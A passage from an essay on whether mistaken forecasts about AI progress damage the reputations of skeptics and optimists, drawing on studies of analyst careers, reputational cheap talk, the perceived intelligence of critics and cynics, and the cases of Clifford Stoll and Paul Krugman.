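Hong and Kubik couldn't see what analysts earned, so they tracked moves between firms. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls money managers to choose the best analysts, and Hong and Kubik treated the ten firms with the most winners as high-status. They counted a move from a lower-status firm to one of those ten as good, and the reverse as bad. They ran their tests on analysts with at least three years' experience.

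To measure accuracy, they ranked everyone who covered the same company by the size of their errors:

Score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) ÷ (number of analysts − 1)

Among eight analysts, the best scores 100, the third-best 71.4 and the last 0. The measure of optimism is how often an analyst forecast higher profits than the consensus.

Hong and Kubik report that both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. Extremely inaccurate analysts were about 62% more likely to move down, and extremely accurate ones were about 52% more likely to move up. Among analysts of equal accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

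The 90% is relative to a low base rate. Only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at lower-status firms made a good move in a given year, and extreme optimism added roughly 2.5 percentage points. That estimate is barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller. The most pessimistic tenth of analysts moved up and down about as often as others of the same accuracy.

These results allow a rough comparison of inaccurate optimists with inaccurate pessimists. The statistical model assigns points for each trait, adds them up and converts the total into the probability of a move. In the table, zero stands for an analyst in the most accurate tenth who is neither unusually optimistic nor unusually pessimistic.

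| Analyst in the least accurate tenth | Points towards a bad move | Points towards a good move |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most optimistic | 0.533 − 0.403 = 0.130 | −0.642 + 0.366 = −0.276 |
| Among the most pessimistic | 0.526 + 0.040 = 0.566 | −0.586 − 0.040 = −0.626 |

On these figures, inaccurate optimists lost much less than inaccurate pessimists. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what the skeptics allege, but it relies on the large assumption that the effects of inaccuracy and optimism are independent. Hong and Kubik did not test this.

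Brokerage firms had reason to favor optimistic analysts, who helped them sell shares and win business from the companies they covered. Hong and Kubik give the example of Merrill Lynch in the 1990s. Its analyst Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and couldn't accept technology companies' figures. After he left, the firm hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the companies' projections. Merrill Lynch gave Blodget the prized assignment of covering Microsoft even after the internet shares he had championed collapsed. During the boom of 1996 to 2000, inaccuracy also raised analysts' chances of moving to lower-status firms by less than it had before. Hong and Kubik see signs that optimism mattered more in those years, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm it.

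Staff at AI companies and investors in AI are in a similar position to these analysts, because their employers profit when others expect rapid progress. Most university researchers and newspaper columnists are not in that position.

A later study, *Career concerns of banking analysts*, suggests that employers valued optimism only when it suited them. It examined analysts who forecast banks' profits, including the profits of banks that might one day hire them. For those banks, analysts' first forecast of the year tended to be relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic. A bank presumably welcomes a low forecast late in the year because it can then beat it. Analysts whose forecasts were more biased in this way were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank, so even pessimism could help an analyst's career when it suited a future employer. Similarly, a columnist whose readers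 subscribe to hear that AI is overrated might benefit from a wrong stagnation forecast.

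## The case that accuracy counts for little in either direction

One view is that wrong forecasts about AI progress, whether of stagnation or of rapid progress, damage hardly anybody's reputation. On this view, audiences choose forecasters for their confidence, their clarity or their agreement with what the audience already believes, and seldom go back to see who was right. People who say that skeptics suffer little for their errors, and people who say the same of optimists, both assume that wrong forecasts do damage somebody's reputation.

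### What people want from forecasters

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson made this argument in Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* He was replying to the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies how well experts predict politics. They had complained that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking whether the forecasts are any good. They also criticized "hedgehogs", experts who rely on one big idea rather than many smaller ones, and said that a chimpanzee choosing at random soundly beats them.

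Hanson had met the same lack of interest when he tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees forecast things like sales and completion dates. Most companies accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but didn't want them. He adds that television stations don't usually choose weather forecasters for their accuracy. A reporter also told him that a large Washington media firm had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

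According to Hanson, accuracy counts for little because forecasts serve other purposes. Readers enjoy a witty columnist, and quoting the same few pundits as everyone else makes them look well read. They also like to associate themselves with someone impressive who takes a clear position, and hedgehogs are easy to understand and classify. Academics earn respect by mastering difficult methods. Managers have to inspire people, and a record of their failed forecasts would get in the way. Hanson thinks companies often prefer overconfident managers, who promise too much but push their teams harder and deliver more.

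This applies equally to both sides of the AI debate. One commentator may explain every development by the growth of computing power, and another by the limits of language models. Both are easy to label and to book for a podcast. If Hanson is right, neither will lose many bookings over a failed forecast, because they weren't invited for their accuracy.

Hedgehogs may also be useful even when their forecasts are poor. In the same issue of Cato Unbound, the economist John Cochrane argues that anyone who tries to track everything in an economy will end up in a muddle, and that a few basic principles are a better guide to policy. Readers may stay with a hedgehog after a bad forecast because they still find the hedgehog's way of thinking helpful.

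Hanson's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some of it is secondhand. A company might also refuse a prediction market because it would be a nuisance to run. Hong and Kubik found that inaccuracy hurt the careers of Wall Street analysts, which counts against the strongest version of Hanson's argument. But several analysts forecast the same company's profits, and everyone soon learns the actual figure. Few people who forecast AI progress face such regular and direct comparison.

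### When people can see the errors

Luu and Zalewski suspect that confidence helps forecasters keep their followers even when they are wrong. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that this depends on whether people can see the errors.

In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant received suggestions from an adviser who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. The researchers invented the advisers and made some about 95% confident and others about 30%. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs, while others were wrong about all five, by roughly 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of those guesses, and at the end they rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

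The second experiment, with 377 people, used five photographs and varied access to information about the adviser's accuracy. Some participants received it free, some never received it, and some had to pay for it. When it was free, the ratings closely resembled those in the first experiment:

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, free information |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
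| Unconfident and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unconfident and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confidence therefore made an inaccurate adviser look worse. But inaccurate advisers still had some influence. In the first experiment, people moved their guesses 54% of the way toward an inaccurate adviser's suggestions, compared with 84% for an accurate one.

When participants couldn't learn who was right, confident advisers scored 3.54 and unconfident ones 3.20, regardless of accuracy. People moved their guesses 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's suggestion and 60% of the way toward an unconfident one's.

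The participants who had to pay to check their adviser are probably the most like the audience of a public debate, where anyone can check a forecast but doing so takes some effort. Checking cost one lottery ticket, and a good guess could earn at most two. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever paid, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confident advisers had the most to lose from being checked, but their confidence made people less likely to check.

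Some AI forecasts are much easier to check than others. When Musk predicts something for "next year", readers can easily tell when that year has passed. Checking Kurzweil's claimed 86% accuracy means grading well over a hundred predictions, which few readers will do. These experiments suggest that confidence should harm Musk's credibility among people who follow his dates, but help Kurzweil's among nearly everyone.

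However, the participants had no loyalty to their advisers and no opinions about the weights of strangers. People who have spent years agreeing with a commentator about AI may be more forgiving of wrong forecasts.

### Near misses and wild misses

People who do check a forecast may not measure the error as a statistician would. The Brier score penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 studies in which most people instead tended to care most about the difference between exactly right and slightly wrong, and less about each further step.

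In one study, participants imagined predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, and rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with the result. Missing by one petal instead of being exactly right lowered the rating by 2.30 points, and each further petal lowered it by no more than 0.95.

They kept this preference when it cost them money. About 500 people watched two statistical models make nine predictions each, then chose one to make a prediction for them. They would receive $1.21, minus one cent for each unit of squared error. One model was exactly right six times and missed the other three by 3, 7 and 11. The other was never exactly right but made no error larger than 7. The average bonuses work out as follows:

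Often exact: $1.21 − (3² + 7² + 11²) ÷ 9 cents ≈ $1.01

Never exact: $1.21 − (123 ÷ 9) cents ≈ $1.07

Even so, 87% chose the model that was often exact.

This preference for exactly right predictions had limits. In another study, 92% of participants chose a model that always missed by 1 over a model that was exactly right twice in ten attempts and missed by 4 or 8 the rest of the time. A futurist who makes wild predictions and gets a few exactly right should therefore not impress people who can see all of the predictions.

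If people judge AGI dates the same way, missing by ten years will damage a forecaster's reputation less than ten times as much as missing by one. That would make extreme forecasts less risky for both skeptics and optimists. But Dietvorst's participants judged numbers and models rather than people with reputations. Most of them also gave up money to get the kind of accuracy they preferred, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that audiences don't care about accuracy.

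### Why experts say what people expect

Even an audience that checks every forecast and reasons perfectly can push experts toward saying what it expects. Economists explain this with the theory of reputational cheap talk. Talk is cheap in their sense when making a statement costs nothing in itself. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, describe the process in four steps:

1. An expert receives a private signal about what will happen. Better experts receive more reliable signals, but in the basic model experts don't know how good they are.
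2. The expert makes a forecast, which may or may not match the signal.
3. An evaluator later sees what happened, and uses both the forecast and the outcome to judge the expert's ability.
4. The expert wants that judgment to be as favourable as possible.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, except in unusual cases, experts will not reveal everything they know, even though correct forecasts make them look good. A surprising signal is more likely than an ordinary one to be noise, and both the expert and the evaluator know this. In the paper's main examples, experts therefore move their forecasts toward what everyone expected beforehand.

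Suppose the public is 80% sure that AI will fail a certain test next year. Half of all experts are informed and always receive a correct signal. The other half are uninformed, and their signals are no better than a coin toss. One expert, who doesn't know which kind she is, receives the signal that AI will pass.

If 50 informed and 50 uninformed experts each forecast a test like this, ten of the informed experts receive the signal that AI will pass, and all ten signals are correct. Twenty-five of the uninformed experts also receive it, but AI passes in only five of those cases. Only 15 of the 35 signals are correct, so the expert should think AI will probably fail even after she receives this signal.

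An evaluator who trusts her to report her signal starts with a 50% belief that she is informed. This rises to 67% if her forecast is correct and drops to zero if it is wrong, because informed experts never err in this example. On average, she can expect to end up with:

If she says "pass": 15/35 × 67% ≈ 29%

If she says "fail": 20/35 × 67% ≈ 38%

She does better by hiding her signal. If the public had been only 60% sure that AI would fail, honesty would have given her 44% and hiding the signal 22%. With a trusting evaluator, hiding is the better choice once the public is more than 75% sure.

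A sensible evaluator will eventually notice if every expert says "fail" whatever the signal. The forecast then reveals nothing about ability, so the evaluator's belief stays at 50% even when AI passes. Being wrong doesn't hurt the expert's reputation, because any other expert would have said the same. This may be why the town gave Alexander's weatherman his job back. But in this theory, errors are harmless only for experts who say what everyone expects. If an expert says "pass" and AI fails, the evaluator's belief in that expert's ability still drops to zero.

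*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys models of expert behavior that can reach opposite results because they start from different assumptions. In one, experts copy each other to share the blame if they are wrong. In another, only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, and experts exaggerate their private information because fewer rivals will share the prize if something surprising happens. In a third, people exaggerate early on to look talented, then ignore new information because changing course would suggest they had been wrong before. A newcomer competing for attention could therefore gain from an extreme forecast about AI in either direction, while an established commentator might have reason never to change position.

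### A test with coloured balls

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested the theory in a laboratory with 94 participants. Each ball had a visible shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core represented the outcome and the shell the expert's signal. In one urn the shell always matched the core, while in the other the shell's colour revealed nothing about the core.

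A computer drew a ball, and a participant playing the expert reported the colour of its shell. Another participant, the evaluator, saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The expert earned more when this estimate was higher. Either six or eight of the ten cores in each urn were blue, so orange was always the surprising colour. Experts had to report blue shells truthfully but could lie about orange ones, and they chose their reporting policy before seeing the shell.

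After some practice, experts chose honesty 49% of the time when six cores were blue and 37% when eight were. They were less honest when the outcome was more predictable, in line with the theory. But only 15% of experts followed the theory individually, switching from mostly honest with six blue cores to mostly lying with eight. About 41% mostly lied in both conditions, and 30% were mostly honest in both, even when it cost them money.

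The evaluators' estimates come close to a direct measurement of what a wrong forecast costs. Subtracting the average estimate after a wrong report from the average after a correct one gives the loss from being wrong:

| Report | Average if correct | Average if wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected colour, 6 blue cores in 10 | 54.4% | 35.4% | 19.0 points |
| Surprising colour, 6 blue cores in 10 | 58.6% | 15.2% | 43.4 points |
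| Expected colour, 8 blue cores in 10 | 56.4% | 30.2% | 26.2 points |
| Surprising colour, 8 blue cores in 10 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 41.9 points |

Experts who were wrong lost much more if their report had been surprising. The rules partly explain this. Nobody could falsely report an orange shell, so an orange report followed by a blue core proved that the ball came from the uninformative urn.

With eight blue cores in ten, blue was the expected colour, and experts lied so often that a wrong blue report was weak evidence about the urn. An evaluator who understood this would have estimated about 44%, but the actual average was 30.2%. When people could see the outcome straight away, they punished conventional errors more than they should have according to the theory.

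Honesty also depended on whether reports were believed. Meloso and colleagues had 47 other participants report to a computer that took every report as honest. When six in ten cores were blue, these participants chose honesty 17 percentage points more often than people who faced human evaluators. When eight in ten were blue and lying was still advantageous, the two groups behaved much the same. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises judging experts by how accurate they turn out to be, not by the advice itself. Forecasting tournaments are one way to do this.

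### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

That advice is hard to follow with AGI, because evaluators may wait decades for an outcome. Meloso and colleagues point out that if a trusting evaluator never sees the outcome, the expert should always name the likelier one. The table gives the expected reputation of the expert whose signal says that AI will pass, again with an evaluator who trusts her:

| | She says "pass" | She says "fail" |
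|---|---|---|
| Public 80% sure of failure, outcome seen | 29% | 38% |
| Public 80% sure of failure, outcome never seen | 29% | 62% |
| Public 60% sure of failure, outcome seen | 44% | 22% |
| Public 60% sure of failure, outcome never seen | 44% | 55% |

When there is no outcome to check the forecast against, hiding the signal helps the forecaster's reputation even if the public is only 60% sure. The evaluator can judge only whether the forecast sounds like something an informed expert would say, and informed experts usually predict the more likely outcome.

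A forecast of AGI by 2045 is almost in this position, because many of the people who make one today will have retired before anyone can check it. A claim that deep learning will one day hit a wall may remain in it indefinitely. Even if a system arrives that some people call AGI, disagreements over what counts, like the one between Huang and Brockman, could prevent people from settling whether a forecast was right. The theory therefore predicts that long-range forecasts will stay close to what each forecaster's audience already believes, and that forecasts with near dates and clear tests will be more honest.

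### Where a difference could still come from

Confidence, clarity and agreement can help a skeptic as easily as an optimist, so on their own they can't explain why one would lose more reputation than the other for being wrong. The experiments don't explain it either. Sah and colleagues' inaccurate advisers erred in both directions. Dietvorst assumed, but did not test, that people mind errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction.

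Mistaken skeptics and optimists can face different penalties if their audiences expect different things. When Matthews dismissed the danger from advanced AI in 2015, most institutions shared his doubts. Inside an AI company in 2026, rapid progress is the conventional forecast, and a colleague who wrongly predicts stagnation can't say that everyone else thought so too. That excuse would work much better for a commentator such as Ed Zitron, whose admirers already share his doubts about AI. A wrong forecast of stagnation can therefore do little harm to a forecaster's reputation with one audience and a lot with another, and the same is true of a wrong forecast of rapid progress.

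These effects could cancel out. If skeptical and enthusiastic audiences were equally large and had equal power over jobs and money, the two errors might harm forecasters equally on average, even though some forecasters would suffer much more than others. But their power is unlikely to be equal, since AI companies and their investors control a great deal of money, while newspaper editors decide who gets a column.

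Optimists' forecasts may also be easier to check, if optimists name dates more often than skeptics do. A confident optimist would then resemble the confident adviser whose errors everyone could see, while a confident skeptic who gave no date would resemble the one whose errors stayed hidden. Wrong forecasts of rapid progress would therefore damage a forecaster's reputation more, even if the audience favored neither side. But a list of missed deadlines such as Keenable's can't show whether optimists do name dates more often.

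## Do critical judgments make people look more intelligent?

Skeptics may have an advantage before anyone can check a forecast, if people assume that critics are smarter than people who praise. Housel's argument that pessimism sounds smart depends on that assumption. The best-known evidence is a pair of experiments that the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1983 as "Brilliant but Cruel".

### Amabile's book reviews

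Clive Thompson's column *A Sad Fact of Life* (2014) describes an experiment in which Amabile gave 55 students, about half of them men, excerpts from two book reviews printed in a single issue of the New York Times. The same person had written both reviews. Amabile removed the writer's name and edited each review into two versions, one positive and one negative. This let her separate the effect of the reviewer's tone from the effect of the book.

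Amabile told Thompson that the students thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", and most thought that reviewer was more competent. They also rated the negative reviewer as crueler and less warm. "By a lot" doesn't specify the size of the gap, and a group of 55 could give only a rough estimate of it.

According to Amabile's abstract, reprinted in *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, readers thought negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert than positive ones, though they liked them significantly less. Better arguments don't seem to explain this, since independent judges rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. Amabile attributed the readers' impressions to their assumptions about which kinds of behavior go with which abilities. Earlier research had apparently suggested the opposite effect, and she contrasted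 its methods with her own.

Amabile opened the paper with a line from Forbes in 1979: "Only pessimism sounds profound. Optimism sounds superficial." Justin Berg quotes it in his chapter of *Creativity at Work*, edited by Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller (2020). The line is about people who expect things to go badly, but the experiments were about people who dislike a book. A reviewer can dislike a novel and still be optimistic about the future of fiction.

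### Criticizing in order to look clever

People may also criticize because they want to look clever. This is a separate claim from Amabile's, since critics can impress an audience without trying to, or try and fail.

Amabile and Glazebrook tested this second claim in 1982 with two experiments. As Berg summarizes them, people became more negative about others' work when they expected an audience of higher status than themselves, and when the researchers had made them feel insecure about their intellectual standing.

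According to Thompson, Gibson and Oberlander (2008) had 117 students watch a short film and write a review to show to a partner. They told some students to make the partner feel warmly toward them and others to appear smart. Those trying to appear smart wrote significantly more negative reviews. Gibson told Thompson that other researchers had not cited or followed up the study much.

Someone who criticizes to impress people may still believe the criticism. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes five experiments that Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki ran with hundreds of undergraduates. Each participant watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam, in two exchanges lasting 15 and 8 seconds, with a supposed fellow student who was working for the researchers. Participants who were trying to seem smart thought the other person was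 less smart. A commentator who wants to look clever might likewise come to sincerely hold a low opinion of other people's forecasts.

Berg combines the two claims into what he calls the "cruelty incentive". If critics look clever, insecure people have a reason to attack ideas whatever their merits, and attacking an idea usually takes less effort than having one. In the AI debate, this could increase the number of dismissive comments and lower their average quality. But these experiments compare groups of people under different instructions or conditions, so they can't show why any particular skeptic doubts AI. Many skeptics have technical or economic reasons, and the merit of those reasons doesn't depend on whether people admire them for being skeptical.

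The incentive to look clever by finding fault also exists on both sides, since critics can attack a skeptic's forecast as easily as an optimist's. Todd's essay claiming that almost everyone had underestimated AI, for example, criticized other forecasters for expecting slower progress than he did.

### What people believe about cynics

Amabile's students judged reviewers by a few paragraphs. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) asked more broadly whether people think cynics are more intelligent, and whether cynics actually are. Cynicism here means the belief that self-interest drives all human behavior, even behavior that looks generous.

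In their first study, participants read about two people, one who believed that most people would lie, cheat or betray if they could gain by it, and one who held an "idealistic" view and trusted people. For each of a series of tasks, participants chose the person they thought was more likely to succeed. Fifteen tasks required mental ability, such as solving a math problem or proofreading a college essay, and six required social skill, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager.

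Three more studies varied the method. One described the trusting person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic" and dropped the social tasks. Another showed participants two people's answers to a questionnaire about human nature. In the third, participants could choose a blend of the two people instead of picking one, so its figures show how cynical they wanted the ideal person to be.

| Participants | Preference for the cynic, mental tasks | Preference for the cynic, social tasks |
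|---|---|---|
| 195 Americans | 70% | 6% |
| 190 Americans, "positive" instead of "idealistic" | 56% | Not asked |
| 137 German students | 62% | 13% |
| 152 British adults, choosing a blend | 56% | 22% |

People in all four groups favored the cynic for mental tasks, but sometimes only slightly. The figure fell from 70% to 56% in the second study (50% would mean no preference). The word "idealistic" may have made the trusting person sound naive, though removing the social tasks could also have made a difference. If the wording was responsible, an AI skeptic will look most intelligent next to a naive enthusiast and gain much less next to someone who is merely hopeful.

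The first study also measured participants' own cynicism, which had no detectable effect on their choices. Even people who trusted others expected the cynic to do better at mental tasks. A skeptical commentator might therefore seem clever to readers who don't share the skepticism.

### What tests of ability show

Stavrova and Ehlebracht then found that cynics generally did slightly worse on ability tests. Among 9,197 German adults, the correlation between cynicism and an index of reading, mathematics and other tests was −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no relationship. It remained negative after they allowed for income, personality and other differences. Among 879 young Germans, those who had scored higher on an ability test at 16 to 18 tended to be less cynical one to seven years later, with a correlation of −0.17.

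The largest dataset covered 192,115 people in 30 countries. Cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy, and −0.19 with education. If cynicism and literacy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.16 means that in a random pair of people from the same country, the more literate one is less cynical about 55% of the time. This contradicts the belief that cynics are usually cleverer, but the correlations are too weak to be a useful guide to any one cynic's ability.

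The correlation between cynicism and literacy also varied by country. It was −0.29 in Denmark, −0.07 in Russia and close to zero in Singapore. People who scored well were more cynical in countries with more corruption and weaker rule of law, where distrust was more likely to be justified. People with the lowest scores were about equally cynical everywhere. Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that distrusting everyone may be a sensible rule for people who can't tell whom to trust.

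Cynical people may share the public's flattering view of their intelligence. In *Broadening Humor*, a study of comic styles, the use of cynical humor had a correlation of 0.14 with self-rated intelligence, but only 0.03 with intelligence test scores.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest that many people think cynics are clever, even if they aren't, because cynics' mistakes stay hidden. Someone who refuses to trust a stranger will never learn whether the stranger would have behaved well. Other people are also less likely to notice the good deals a suspicious person turned down than the money a trusting person lost to a cheat.

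This explanation only partly fits AI. If a skeptic says that AI can't reach gold-medal standard in mathematics, companies will keep building systems anyway, and the public will find out whether the skeptic was right. But people whose doubt stops them from acting, such as an investor who declines to fund a laboratory or a manager who never tries a tool, may not find out what they missed.

Cynicism about people is also different from skepticism about technology. Someone can believe that AI company chiefs exaggerate to raise money and still expect rapid progress. Many people who fear advanced AI distrust the companies building it because they expect those companies to succeed. The cynics in Stavrova and Ehlebracht's research could therefore expect either slow or rapid AI progress. The research also asked about beliefs in only three Western countries, so people elsewhere may not admire cynics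 in the same way.

### Harsh judges of circus acts

To study whether harsh judges make better predictions, Berg asked circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, then tested the forecasts on a large sample of audience members. Some of the professionals were creators, who invent acts, and others were managers, who choose which acts reach the stage.

Circus creators predicted the success of other creators' acts more accurately than managers did. Managers did no better, statistically, than people with no circus expertise, and they undervalued the most original acts. They also gave the acts lower marks for quality on average. People who liked the acts more were better at picking the ones that audiences would enjoy, especially among the most original.

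Harshness may not have caused the managers' errors. In a follow-up experiment, Berg found signs that creators did better partly because their job involves coming up with ideas, which may keep them open to unusual ones. Creators also overrated their own acts. An AI researcher might similarly judge other laboratories' work well but be too hopeful about his own, so these results don't favor optimists in general.

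Amabile's book-review experiments measured how intelligent critics seemed, but they included no forecasts that could be checked. Berg's circus study did include such forecasts, but he did not ask whether the harsh managers seemed more intelligent than the generous creators. To learn whether people admire critics whose predictions are poor, someone would need to measure perceived intelligence and accuracy in the same study.

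### When criticism lowers credibility

Criticism can reduce a critic's credibility. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible*, found that consumers considered negative reviewers less credible than positive ones when the negative reviewers broke a norm of giving positive feedback. Kim and Goodman argue that people expect most reviews to be positive and find a reviewer who defies that expectation less credible. Criticism did not reduce credibility where people expected negative reviews.

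This doesn't necessarily contradict Amabile, because a reader can think a reviewer is clever without trusting the review. But it makes her result a poor basis for predicting how an audience will receive an AI skeptic. A skeptic could lose credibility simply by being negative at a company's product launch, where everyone expects enthusiasm, but wouldn't have that problem in a newsletter devoted to debunking AI, where readers expect negativity.

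Seeming clever doesn't guarantee influence either. Wu (2013) describes conflicting research on whether bad reviews hurt sales. One analysis of user reviews on Yahoo! Movies supported the view that unfavorable reviews reduce box-office revenue. Other researchers used data from the same site and concluded that the number of reviews mattered, not whether they were favorable.

Thompson began his column because his cranky tweets spread more widely than his cheerful ones, but he also points to the success of Upworthy, a website of uplifting stories. Both gloomy and hopeful AI forecasters can find large audiences.

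### From book reviews to AI forecasts

Neither Amabile nor Gibson asked anyone to rate a forecaster, and Stavrova and Ehlebracht's participants judged people by their views of human nature. Applying this work to AI forecasts requires assuming that a forecast resembles a review. Sometimes it does, as when Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, but a researcher who calculates that AI progress will slow because computing power is running short might not be criticizing anyone.

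It is also hard to decide which forecasts count as negative. Thompson raises the same problem with political writing: a manifesto for social change criticizes the present but is hopeful about the future. In AI, the tone of a forecast and the speed of progress it predicts can vary independently, as these invented examples show:

| | Predicts little progress | Predicts rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
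| **Harsh or alarming** | "The AI boom is built on hype." | "AI will soon escape our control." |
| **Warm or reassuring** | "AI will remain a handy tool, and your job is safe." | "AI will soon cure terrible diseases." |

If Amabile's result carries over, both forecasters in the top row will look more intelligent than those in the bottom row. That would help people who warn of catastrophe just as much as skeptics who mock the industry. A scathing skeptic and a cheerful company chief differ in both tone and forecast, so comparing them can't establish which difference made the skeptic look more intelligent.

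Amabile's students could never discover that a negative reviewer had been mistaken about a book. Her result therefore applies best to the period before a forecast's outcome is known, or to forecasts too vague to ever have a clear outcome.

Even a large advantage at the start wouldn't make errors cheaper. Suppose people rate forecasters' intelligence from 1 to 5. They give a harsh forecaster 4.0 if her forecast comes true and 3.0 if it fails, and give a warm forecaster 3.5 and 2.5. The cost of being wrong is then:

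Harsh forecaster: 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0

Warm forecaster: 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0

Both forecasters lose the same amount when they fail, but the harsh one still looks more intelligent afterward. Someone who compared the two only after they failed would see the half-point gap and might conclude that people had forgiven the harsh one more readily. This could explain part of the impression that skeptics escape punishment for their errors.

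Being wrong might also affect harsh critics' reputations differently. They could lose their advantage once people see their errors, as Sah and colleagues' confident advisers did. A scornful dismissal of a forecast that later comes true is easy to quote back. Or people might decide that a clever critic was just unlucky.

An experiment with invented forecasters could test this by varying their tone, their forecasts and the outcomes. It would need to measure more than perceived intelligence, because Amabile's readers liked negative reviewers less, and Stavrova and Ehlebracht's participants rarely chose the cynic for social tasks. An editor may care mainly about whether a columnist seems clever, but someone choosing a colleague has to work with that person every day. After a failed forecast, a harsh critic might still seem intelligent but find that few people want to help.

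## Famous dismissals of new technologies and what became of their authors

Some skeptics are famous mainly for being wrong. People regularly rediscover old dismissals of the internet or the space rocket and share them for laughs. This ridicule can lower strangers' opinion of a forecaster, but it may not be a heavy penalty if he keeps his readers, his work and the respect of colleagues. Three well-documented cases give some idea of whether forecasters do keep them.

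### Clifford Stoll on the internet

On 27 February 1995 Newsweek ran "The Internet? Bah!" by Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades. Stoll wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". He replied "Uh, sure" to a prediction that people would soon buy books over the internet, and asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the article in full.

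Amazon began selling books online within months of Stoll's *Newsweek* column, and Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of the year, according to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017). Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published that spring, was just as wrong. In extracts that Poynter (2015) reproduces, he said video on demand would remain a dream and recommended the fax machine over email.

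Much of Stoll's article described the internet of 1995 accurately. He had spent 15 minutes searching for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar without finding it, and he saw no trustworthy way to send money online. But he mistook faults that engineers could fix for permanent ones. His complaint that computers isolate people has aged better.

In 2010, after the article had resurfaced, Stoll replied "Wrong? Yep" in a comment preserved in Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*. He said he had been arguing against many claims that the internet would solve everyone's problems, and that he now reminds himself he might be wrong. In 2017 Newsweek, which had originally published the article, mocked Stoll by marking it up in red, writing "WRONG" beside his remark that nobody could take a laptop to the beach.

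Quartz's *In 1995, this astronomer predicted the Internet's greatest failure* says that just about everyone "ruthlessly mocked" Stoll. Yet he had given a TED talk by the time The Next Web rediscovered his 1995 article in 2010. In his two accounts, W. Joseph Campbell, the journalism professor behind The 1995 Blog, mentions no job, contract or invitation that Stoll lost. This is only weak evidence that Stoll lost nothing, because publishers seldom announce that they have decided against commissioning a book.

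### Paul Krugman and the fax machine

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a column for the technology magazine Red Herring, the economist Paul Krugman (1998) forecast that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He also wrote that by about 2005 people would see that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

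In May 2000, long before the forecast's deadline, the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted it on a mailing list, astonished, and guessed that the network equipment maker Cisco alone was worth more than the world's fax industry. He was replying to Robin Hanson, who had called Krugman well worth reading. Hanson (2000) answered in *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, "I said he was worth reading; I didn't say he was always right." He admitted that he had winced at the forecast, but it didn't change his opinion of Krugman.

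In 2013 critics circulated Krugman's old quotation about the internet to discredit his doubts about Bitcoin. In Business Insider's *Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*, he explained that he had written it for the New York Times Magazine's 100th anniversary, in a piece meant to be fun and provocative. He claimed no special expertise in technology, but said Bitcoin raised questions about money. Snopes found that he had misremembered, since the anniversary piece came out in 1996 and didn't mention fax machines. Krugman then said he must have written the Red Herring column that contained the quotation in a hurry and later confused the two pieces, and that he "got it wrong".

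Krugman was plainly wrong about the internet's growth. His forecast that its economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's is harder to score, partly because nobody has a figure for the fax machine's impact. Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner, whom Snopes quotes, countered in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion. But a company can be worth a great deal without making the whole economy more productive. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine and the Economy* calls the economic forecast "completely defensible", since productivity grew slowly in the internet age. In a 2023 column, Krugman likewise found no great productivity boom over 25 years and said that the skeptics had won "hands down".

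Krugman's deadline was 2005, not 2023, and judged by that date his forecast looks worse than his defenders suggest. He accepts that information technology modestly raised growth from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, which covers nearly the whole period of his forecast. He also said of his doubts about a productivity boom, "I was wrong, OK?" (quoted in Econlib, 2014).

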